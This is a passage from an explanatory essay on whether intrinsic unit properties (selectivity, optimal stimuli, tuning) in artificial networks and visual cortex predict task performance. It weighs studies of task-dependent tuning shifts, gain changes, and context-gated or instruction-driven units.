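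A penalty this large may also interfere with learning useful features of any kind at the start of training. An average selectivity of 0.3 would add 6 to the loss, almost as much as the classification loss of a network that assigns equal probability to 1,000 classes (about 6.9). With α = −1, applying the penalty from the beginning made little difference. Encouraging more selectivity early in training did not help. These results show that strongly suppressing selectivity at the start is harmful, but they don't establish that the full early peak is necessary.

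Ranadive and colleagues speculate that selective units provide a crude shortcut early in training. Early and late layers respond to images in similar ways at first, which suggests that the network is still close to linear. Later layers may then use class signals directly from the early ones. In their account, the network develops better features as training continues and depends less on the shortcut. It is still unknown why selectivity helps early in training.

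Whether selectivity helps also depends on which images the network has to classify. Ranadive and colleagues cite a follow-up by Leavitt and Morcos in which more selective networks were more robust to adversarial images, which an attacker has altered to cause errors. Less selective networks were more robust to naturalistic disturbances of the images.

### Selectivity for orientation, faces and language

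Results for class selectivity may not apply to other kinds of selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Ukita, in which convolutional networks with more orientation-selective units tended to generalise better. Removing highly orientation-selective units also reduced accuracy more than removing less selective ones. According to Amjad and colleagues, this difference appeared in the shallow layers, while removing filters from deeper layers had little effect overall.

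Ukita's result is the clearest evidence here that a unit property matters. Orientation is a simple feature that many classes share, so losing selectivity for it can affect images of almost every class. Lima and colleagues measured orientation selectivity with gratings rather than the task's images, so Ukita's result suggests that a property measured without those images could still identify important units. However, his experiment doesn't involve optimal stimuli either.

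The evidence from face recognition is more mixed. Wang and colleagues showed 500 photographs of 50 celebrities to a VGG-16 network trained on faces. They called a unit identity-selective if its average response differed significantly between people, a looser criterion than a high class selectivity index. Linear readouts could recognise people from these units but not from the remaining ones, even when the two groups were the same size.

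This result supports a unit-level description, because combining the unselective units did not make up for the lack of information in each one. But it follows partly from how Wang and colleagues defined the groups. They classed every unit with a clear difference in response between people as selective, so the remaining units had little or no such difference.

Removing selective units from the network had smaller effects. Wang and colleagues distinguished units that strongly prefer one person from units that strongly prefer several. Removing all the single-person units reduced recognition about as much as removing a random 10% of all units, while removing all the multiple-person units had little effect on performance. Removing both kinds did about as much damage as removing a random 30%, so each kind seems able to compensate for the loss of the other, as the redundancy argument predicts. Whether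 selective units matter more than randomly chosen ones depends on how many there are. They don't if the two kinds together make up about 30% of the network.

Results from language networks are also mixed. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos discuss two studies from 2019. Dalvi and colleagues found that removing units selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective ones. Amjad and colleagues reported that some of these features were concentrated in a few units, while other features were spread over many. When Donnelly and Roegiest removed a well-known "sentiment neuron", whose response tracks whether a text is positive or negative, the network still recognised sentiment almost as well as before. A unit can thus track a feature closely even when the network has other ways of representing it.

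## Whether tuning shifts with the task

Tsai and Cox offer two explanations for the weak performance of their intrinsic measures. One is that the ranking of networks may differ from task to task. The other is that neural circuits can reshape their tuning to suit the task, perhaps constantly, so that intrinsic properties "may not mean much". If a unit's optimal stimulus changes with the task, one found outside the task may be a poor predictor of how the unit responds during it.

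This second explanation takes up a single clause and is supported by one citation, Gilbert and Sigman (2007). *Brain States* reviews top-down influences, the effects of higher stages of the brain on earlier ones. Gilbert and Sigman argue that an area of cortex performs different calculations on its input depending on what the animal attends to, what it expects and which perceptual task it is doing.

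A response can change with the task without the tuning changing, so the argument depends on what kind of change occurs.

### Gain and tuning

Take again the hypothetical orientation-tuned neuron with a maximum rate of 50 spikes per second and a tuning width of 20 degrees, and suppose that it prefers edges at 90 degrees:

f(θ) = 50 exp(−(θ − 90)² / (2 × 20²)).

A change of gain multiplies the whole curve by a constant. With a gain of 1.5, the response rises from 50 to 75 at 90 degrees and from 30 to 45 at 110 degrees. The preferred orientation is still 90 degrees, and the response at 110 degrees is still 61% of the maximum. Tsai and Cox's four intrinsic measures depend only on where the optimal and invariant stimuli lie and on responses relative to the maximum, so a change of gain doesn't affect them.

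A shift of tuning moves the peak of the response curve. If the peak moves from 90 to 100 degrees, the response at 80 degrees falls from 44 to 30, while the response at 100 degrees rises from 44 to 50. Multiplying the old curve by a single factor cannot produce the new one. An experimenter can therefore distinguish a shift from a change of gain by showing the same stimuli in both tasks and plotting the responses in one task against those in the other. The points fall on a straight line through the origin if the gain changed and form a loop if the tuning shifted.

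The width can change too. If it narrows from 20 to 15 degrees, the peak stays at 90 degrees, but the response at 110 degrees falls from 61% to 41% of the maximum.

| Change to the curve | Optimal stimulus | Spectral complexity | Path potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of 1.5 | Same | Same | Same |
| Peak moves from 90 to 100 degrees | Different | Same | Same |
| Width narrows from 20 to 15 degrees | Same | Same | Can differ |

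The middle row complicates Tsai and Cox's argument. Plain stripes at 100 degrees have the same spectral complexity as plain stripes at 90 degrees, and the response falls away from the new peak just as it did from the old one. A true shift of tuning can therefore leave every intrinsic score unchanged. After a shift, a score measured outside the task may be wrong for the task, for instance if a unit's preference changes from stripes to a plaid, or it may still be correct but miss the change that matters for performance.

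Changes in gain can affect performance without changing the intrinsic scores or making them wrong. If the neuron has Poisson noise, a gain of 1.5 multiplies its Fisher information by 1.5, and the best possible precision over one second improves from 3.3 to 2.7 degrees.

Changing the gain at one stage can also shift the tuning at the next. Suppose a unit adds the responses of two neurons that prefer 80 and 100 degrees, each with a width of 20 degrees. The sum peaks at 90 degrees. Doubling the gain of the second neuron moves the peak to about 94 degrees, although neither neuron's tuning has shifted. Whether tuning shifts can therefore depend on which stage one measures.

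### The same lines under two tasks

The most direct evidence in Gilbert and Sigman's review comes from the primary visual cortex (V1), the first part of the cortex to process images. Li, Piëch and Gilbert (2004), in *Perceptual learning and top-down influences in primary visual cortex*, trained monkeys to do two tasks with the same displays of five short lines. In the bisection task, the monkey judged which neighbour the middle of three parallel lines was closer to. In the vernier task, it judged the sideways offset between lines placed end to end. The parallel set and the end-to-end set each had five possible offsets, which gave 25 displays. A cue before each display indicated which task to do.

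This design varies the task but not the stimuli. Li and colleagues plotted each neuron's response against the offset of the parallel lines, once for each task. In the example that Gilbert and Sigman show, the response varied more with this offset during the bisection task, where the offset mattered, than during the vernier task, where it did not. Over half of the V1 neurons showed such a difference. Gilbert and Sigman state that multiplying the curve by a constant could not explain its change of shape, so this was not a change of gain. The difference was present from the start of the response, presumably because the cue had prepared the monkey for the task.

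These results support Tsai and Cox's premise, but the tuning that changed was to the offsets, which describe how several lines are arranged. A V1 neuron responds to a line in a small part of the visual field, its receptive field, and lines outside this region can raise or lower that response. The task may have changed the influence of these outside lines without changing the neuron's preferred pattern inside the receptive field. Gilbert and Sigman report that attention has very little effect on V1 neurons' responses to a single bar or grating shown alone, and much larger effects when the target is part of a complex scene. A search for the optimal stimulus that used only the receptive field might therefore find nearly the same pattern in both tasks.

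Another experiment they describe used contours made of separate line segments against a cluttered background. As the contour became easier to see, V1 neurons responded more strongly, and the increase was steeper when the monkey was looking for the contour than when it was doing a bisection task on the opposite side of the visual field. The response could double. This is weaker evidence for a task effect, because the monkey also attended to different places in the two conditions. Li, Piëch and Gilbert (2008), in *Learning to Link Visual Contours*, conclude that linking contour segments in V1 depends strongly on training and on top-down influences specific to contour detection.

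Neurons in the middle temporal area (MT) normally respond to moving stimuli and not to static shapes. After experimenters trained monkeys to associate a static arrow with a patch of moving dots, the arrow alone made MT neurons respond. This is hard to explain by gain, because multiplying a response of zero by any factor still gives zero. Gilbert and Sigman mention two interpretations, that the response reflected recall of the associated motion or that the neurons had begun to encode the arrow itself. Under either interpretation, a search for the neurons' optimal stimulus before training could not have predicted the response.

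### Evidence that attention changes gain

Other experiments have found that attention to a stimulus inside the receptive field acts like an increase in its contrast. Gilbert and Sigman cite three such studies, from 1999 to 2006. If a task had no other effect, it would hardly matter to intrinsic measures. Tsai and Cox's searches hold stimulus energy constant, so they already leave out the effect of contrast.

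Attention to a feature, such as a colour or a direction of motion, changes the gain of some neurons more than others. In V4, an intermediate visual area, the effect depends on whether the neuron is tuned to the attended colour or orientation, and it occurs wherever the stimulus is. MT neurons show the same pattern for directions of motion. If each neuron's tuning curve changes only in gain, the population's average intrinsic score stays the same. A population-level measure could still detect the change, because neurons tuned to the attended feature contribute more to the distances between responses to different stimuli.

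Gilbert and Sigman accept that gain changes occur, but think that they "may only reveal the tip of the iceberg". They propose that a neuron receives thousands of connections from its neighbours, that only a small fraction of these are effective at any time, and that feedback from higher areas selects which ones. The neuron's tuning could then differ between tasks without any change in its wiring.

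Later modelling work suggests that their best example, the changes seen in bisection training, may not require more than gain. *Adaptive Gain Modulation in V1 Explains Contextual Modifications during Bisection Learning* (2009) explains these changes by an adjustable gain in a small network model of V1, where top-down signals and sensory input meet in a recurrent circuit, meaning one whose neurons also influence one another. This is consistent with the finding that the measured curves changed shape, because changing the gain of some neurons in such a circuit can reshape the curves of the rest, as in the example of the two added neurons. The two accounts differ on the mechanism, but a change in the measured curve can affect an intrinsic measure whatever causes it.

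*Perceptual Learning via Modification of Cortical Top-Down Signals* (Schäfer, Vasilaki and Senn, 2007) gives a reason why the brain might shift tuning with the task. The connections in V1 that help an animal see faint lines make it harder to compare the brightness of line segments. If practice at the brightness task rewired V1, it would impair other abilities. In their model, practice changes only the top-down signal sent during that task, which recruits inhibition and raises the gain of neurons. The connections within V1 and those bringing in sensory input stay the same. Tuning can therefore differ between tasks without practice at one permanently impairing another.

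*A Feedback Model of Attention Explains the Diverse Effects of Attention* (2016) maps a simulated neuron's receptive field by presenting a probe at 225 positions while the model attends to different places. Attention to a point inside the receptive field shrinks the field and moves it towards that point. Attention to a point just outside the field expands it slightly in that direction. The simulations imitate earlier recordings. For an intrinsic measure, such a shift would move the optimal stimulus within the image but might not change its pattern.

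### Recent evidence from people and mice

The idea that tuning depends on the task is still current. The 2025 review *How perceptual learning rewires brain connectivity* describes top-down connections as changing neuronal tuning to retain task-relevant information and discard the rest. New measurements partly support this, although several of them do not measure the tuning of single neurons.

*Attention Alters Population Spatial Frequency Tuning* (2025) reports brain imaging of people who looked for target letters in one of two overlapping streams of letters, one containing only coarse detail and the other only fine detail. In the first three areas of the visual cortex, the preferred level of detail shifted towards that of the attended stream. This preference was measured for each voxel, a small block of tissue containing a great many neurons. A voxel's summed response would shift towards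 fine detail even if attention only raised the gain of the neurons that prefer fine detail. The result therefore shows that the tuning of populations shifted, but it doesn't establish whether the tuning of single neurons did.

*Geometric reshaping of task-relevant representations in the primary visual cortex* (Corbo, Caglar and colleagues, 2026) compared V1 population responses in mice trained to respond to one orientation and ignore another, recorded as they did the task, with responses in untrained mice that passively viewed the same stimuli. In the trained mice, the clouds of responses to the two orientations were more compact and had fewer dimensions from the earliest part of the response, and they moved further apart during the trial. A linear readout could also separate them more accurately.

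Corbo and colleagues measured the population on task stimuli, so their result is extrinsic in the terms of the 2015 comparison, and it links a change in geometry directly to the accuracy of a readout. But it does not isolate the effect of the current task, because the two groups differed both in training and in whether they were performing a task, and no mouse saw the stimuli under two different tasks. The compactness of the earliest responses could be a lasting effect of training.

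Other studies have found that tuning stays much the same when the task changes. In *Recurrent Processing Drives Perceptual Plasticity* (2020), people practised telling apart very similar orientations, and imaging after the training showed changes in the orientation-specific responses of the superficial layers of V1. Eight participants were scanned again while they viewed the same stimuli but had to detect changes in contrast, a task matched in difficulty to the first. The changes from training were still present, although orientation was irrelevant to the new task. This conflicts with Li and colleagues' report that the new properties of V1 neurons appear only during the trained task.

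The conflict may come from what the participants and monkeys had learned. Gilbert and Sigman also mention monkeys whose V1 neurons became more sharply tuned to orientation after practice at an orientation task. Practice could have lastingly changed how these neurons respond to a simple pattern, whereas the influence of surrounding lines could vary with the task. The 2020 study could also have missed a moderate effect of the task, because it had eight participants and imaging has coarse resolution.

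Jeon, Fuchs and colleagues (2022), in *Existing function in primary visual cortex is not perturbed*, followed the same V1 neurons in mice over time. They connected the neurons to a device that rewarded the mouse when it produced certain patterns of activity. The neurons' activity changed significantly during this task, but their tuning to visual stimuli, measured outside the task, did not. Tuning therefore remained a stable description of the neurons while the mice learned an unrelated skill, but it did not reveal the change in activity during the task.

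How much tuning shifts with the task also seems to depend on the brain area. Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022), in *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, asked 32 people to accept or reject pictures of trees for planting. In one context the right answer depended on how many branches the tree had, and in the other on how many leaves. They trained linear readouts on brain imaging data to recognise one of these features in the context where it was relevant, then tested them in the context where it was not. The readouts still worked in early visual cortex, but they did not work reliably in regions of the frontal and parietal cortex, because responses there had become less sensitive to the irrelevant feature.

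People whose frontal and parietal responses separated the two tasks more cleanly made choices that followed the two rules more closely. The rank correlation was 0.38 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 0.27 in the parietal region. Flesch and colleagues also reanalysed recordings from single neurons in the frontal cortex of two monkeys that judged either the colour or the motion of dots. In one monkey, about 65% of the responsive neurons were selective for colour in the colour task or for motion in the motion task, with a strong bias towards colour. The other monkey's neurons were only weakly sensitive to motion, even when it was relevant.

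Together, these experiments provide evidence that frontal cortex responses depend on the task and that context influences V1. They provide much weaker evidence that a V1 neuron's preferred pattern changes from task to task. Tsai and Cox's optimal stimuli correspond most closely to that preferred pattern, because their networks resemble the early visual cortex more than the frontal cortex.

### Units that switch on and off

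Artificial networks allow a more direct test because an experimenter can present any stimulus under any task and then remove units. Flesch and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on a simplified version of the tree task. Each image contained a blurred blob, which the network had to classify by its horizontal position in one context and its vertical position in the other. An additional input indicated the context.

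The outcome depended on the size of the random starting weights. Networks that started with small weights changed their hidden layer considerably during training, and up to about 60% of its units came to respond in only one of the two contexts. Flesch and colleagues call these units task-specific and the others task-agnostic. Setting all the task-agnostic units to zero did not reduce accuracy, but doing the same to the task-specific units reduced it to about 70%, roughly what a network would score by applying one compromise rule in both contexts.

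Networks that started with large weights learned up to ten times faster, mostly by adjusting the readout, while their hidden weights stayed close to their random starting values. When Flesch and colleagues removed units from these networks, the kind of unit made no substantial difference. Of the two kinds of network, these are more like Tsai and Cox's, which also combine nearly random filters with a trained readout. A network can therefore solve both tasks without its hidden units becoming specialised, even when an input identifies the task.

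The task-specific units work through a simple mechanism. Each hidden unit adds a constant c, which depends on the context, to its weighted image input and applies ReLU to the total. Suppose the image input is at most 1, for an image that matches the unit's weights exactly, and equals cos δ for an image at an angle δ from that match. The response is then

max(0, cos δ + c).

The next table shows what happens for four values of c.

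| Context input c | Response to the optimal image | Response at 60 degrees from it | Second as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 67% |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| −1.5 | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

The context changes how sharply the unit responds and can silence it, but the optimal image stays the same whenever the unit responds. Flesch and colleagues found that most task-specific units had opposite context weights for the two tasks, so each of these units was active in one task and silent in the other. Their optimal images do not shift. An intrinsic description made in the right context would correctly show what each unit responds to, but an average over all units would not show which are active in a given task.

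The network's output must depend on horizontal position in one context and on vertical position in the other, so the image that drives it most has to change. Switching hidden units on and off therefore shifts the output's tuning. This is the extreme version of the earlier example, in which doubling one neuron's gain moved the peak of the sum.

### Units that reverse their preference

Riveland and Pouget (2024), in *Natural language instructions induce compositional generalization in networks of neurons*, found units whose preferred stimulus does change. They studied recurrent networks on a set of 50 simple laboratory tasks. In each trial, a network receives stimuli at certain angles and a written instruction, which a pretrained language model has converted into numbers, and must respond at the correct angle. They trained networks on 45 of the tasks and tested them on the other five using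 only the instructions. The best kind of network averaged 83% correct on its first attempt at a new task.

Some of the tasks come in opposite pairs. In "Go", the network responds in the direction of the stimulus, and in "AntiGo" it responds in the opposite direction. In one successful network, the preferred direction of unit 42 changed by 180 degrees between the "Pro" and "Anti" versions, even though the network had not been trained on AntiGo. A positive gain could not produce this change, because multiplying a tuning curve by a positive number does not move its peak.

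Other units changed in similar ways. One responded most when two stimuli were close together if the task was to respond to matching stimuli, and most when they were far apart if the task was to respond to non-matching ones. Another accumulated evidence about which of two stimuli was stronger, and did so in the opposite direction when the instruction was to choose the weaker one.

The network's weights stayed the same, so its tuning changed only because the instruction changed. A network with fixed weights can therefore shift its tuning if it receives a signal about the task.

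Unit 42's tuning can also be described as stable relative to the output. If its preferred stimulus direction reverses when the required response reverses, its preferred response direction stays the same. This makes sense for a network that uses one set of output weights for all its tasks. The same output units must produce the response in every task, so the stimuli that activate them have to change. A network that gets a new readout for each task doesn't have this constraint.

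Gilbert and Sigman discuss the corresponding problem in the brain. If a neuron's tuning changes but later stages keep interpreting its activity in the same way, they will misinterpret it. After the shift in the first example, a response of 44 spikes per second would mean 90 or 110 degrees instead of 80 or 100. Gilbert and Sigman answer that the higher areas can interpret the response correctly because they sent the signal that changed the tuning.

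Riveland and Pouget connect the changes in tuning to performance, though only loosely. In one held-out task, the network had to pick the weaker of two stimuli in one sensory channel while ignoring the other channel. A network using one language model was right 82% of the time, while a network using another was right 6% of the time and contained units that failed to reverse their accumulation. Riveland and Pouget chose these as examples, and they don't report how many units reverse or how closely the share of reversals tracks accuracy.

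One population-level measure tests whether a linear readout trained to distinguish two tasks in one channel, such as choosing the stronger and choosing the weaker stimulus, can also distinguish the corresponding tasks in the other channel. Across held-out tasks, this measure had a correlation of 0.61 with performance, explaining 37% of the variance. It is extrinsic because it uses task stimuli and the identity of the tasks.

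### Adaptation without a gain in accuracy

Even when a network's responses adapt to its task, the degree of adaptation need not explain its accuracy. In *Effects of noise and metabolic cost on cortical task representations*, Stroud, Wojcik and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks of 50 units to predict a reward from the combination of a colour and a shape. The shape was also either thick or thin, but this did not affect the reward. They varied the amount of noise in the units and the strength of a penalty on high activity, which represents the energy that real neurons use.

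With little noise and a weak penalty, a linear readout could easily tell from the units' responses whether the shape was thick or thin. With more of either, this became difficult because the networks no longer represented that irrelevant feature strongly. Nearly all the networks still performed well, except those with both high noise and a strong penalty, and performance was similarly high in the three settings that Stroud and colleagues examined most closely. A network that filters out the irrelevant feature can therefore be as accurate as one that keeps it. In recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys learning the same associations, activity moved towards representing only the relevant features.

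Adapting to the task may be necessary for good performance in noisy circuits with a limited energy supply, such as those in the brain. In an artificial network without these constraints, responses to irrelevant features may do no harm because the readout can ignore them, which limits what a shift in tuning can explain about the network's performance.

### Whether shifting explains the 2015 result

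The networks in the 2015 regression could not shift their tuning, because their random filters stayed fixed and the networks received no signal about the task. A unit would have responded the same way to a given face patch whether the network was matching faces or recognising cars. Shifting tuning therefore cannot explain why the intrinsic measures explained only 34% of the variance. Tsai and Cox's remark is a reason to expect trouble with intrinsic measures in other systems, but their own data do not test it.

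A fixed tuning can suit one task better than another. The neuron that prefers 90 degrees cannot tell edges at 85 and 95 degrees apart, but with the same tuning it can distinguish edges at 105 and 115 degrees, which lie on the flank of its tuning curve. For the same reason, networks with fixed tuning can rank differently on different tasks, so Tsai and Cox's first explanation is possible for their networks, though the second is not.

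The two explanations also call for different measurements. If tuning is fixed and suits some tasks but not others, a measure has to compare the tuning with the task's images, as explanation power does, but investigators can take it at any time. If tuning shifts, they have to measure it while the system is performing the task, and using the task's images is not enough. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the same 25 displays produced different tuning curves in the two tasks, so showing the monkeys the bisection displays during the vernier task would have produced the wrong curves for bisection. An intrinsic property, such as the optimal stimulus, would also reflect any shift if investigators searched for it while the animal performed the task.

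The argument from shifting tuning is therefore mainly about the system's state during measurement. It does not by itself favour extrinsic measures over intrinsic ones, as Tsai and Cox imply.

Whether the argument applies at all depends on how the task can influence the units:

| System | Receives a signal about the task | Weights change between tasks | Can its tuning shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsai and Cox's random networks | No | Only in the readout | No |
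| Trained image network, frozen, with a new readout | No | Only in the readout | No |
| Image network retrained for a new task | No | Yes | Yes, through training |
| Flesch and colleagues' networks | Yes | No | Hidden units switch on and off, and the output shifts |
| Riveland and Pouget's networks | Yes | No | Yes, with the instruction |
| The brain | Yes | Yes, through learning | Yes, to a degree that varies between areas |

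Most of the trained image classifiers used to relate unit properties to accuracy belong in the second row, since their weights no longer change and they have no input for the task. Their tuning is as fixed as that of the random networks. Retraining can change tuning, but more slowly, as with the white-dog detector that became a waterfall detector. After retraining a network, researchers can simply measure its units again.

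The argument is serious for networks that receive instructions, and it would be fairly easy to test. In a collection of networks that each perform many tasks, one could search for every unit's optimal stimulus once with the correct instruction and once without any, then compare how well the two sets of measures explain accuracy on each task. If intrinsic measures are weak because tuning shifts, those taken under the correct instruction should do much better. None of the studies discussed here made this comparison. The choice of measures would also matter, as Riveland and Pouget's unit 42 shows. A preferred direction and its opposite would have the same score on most summaries of a tuning curve, so the test would need a measure that compares the optimal stimulus with what the task requires.
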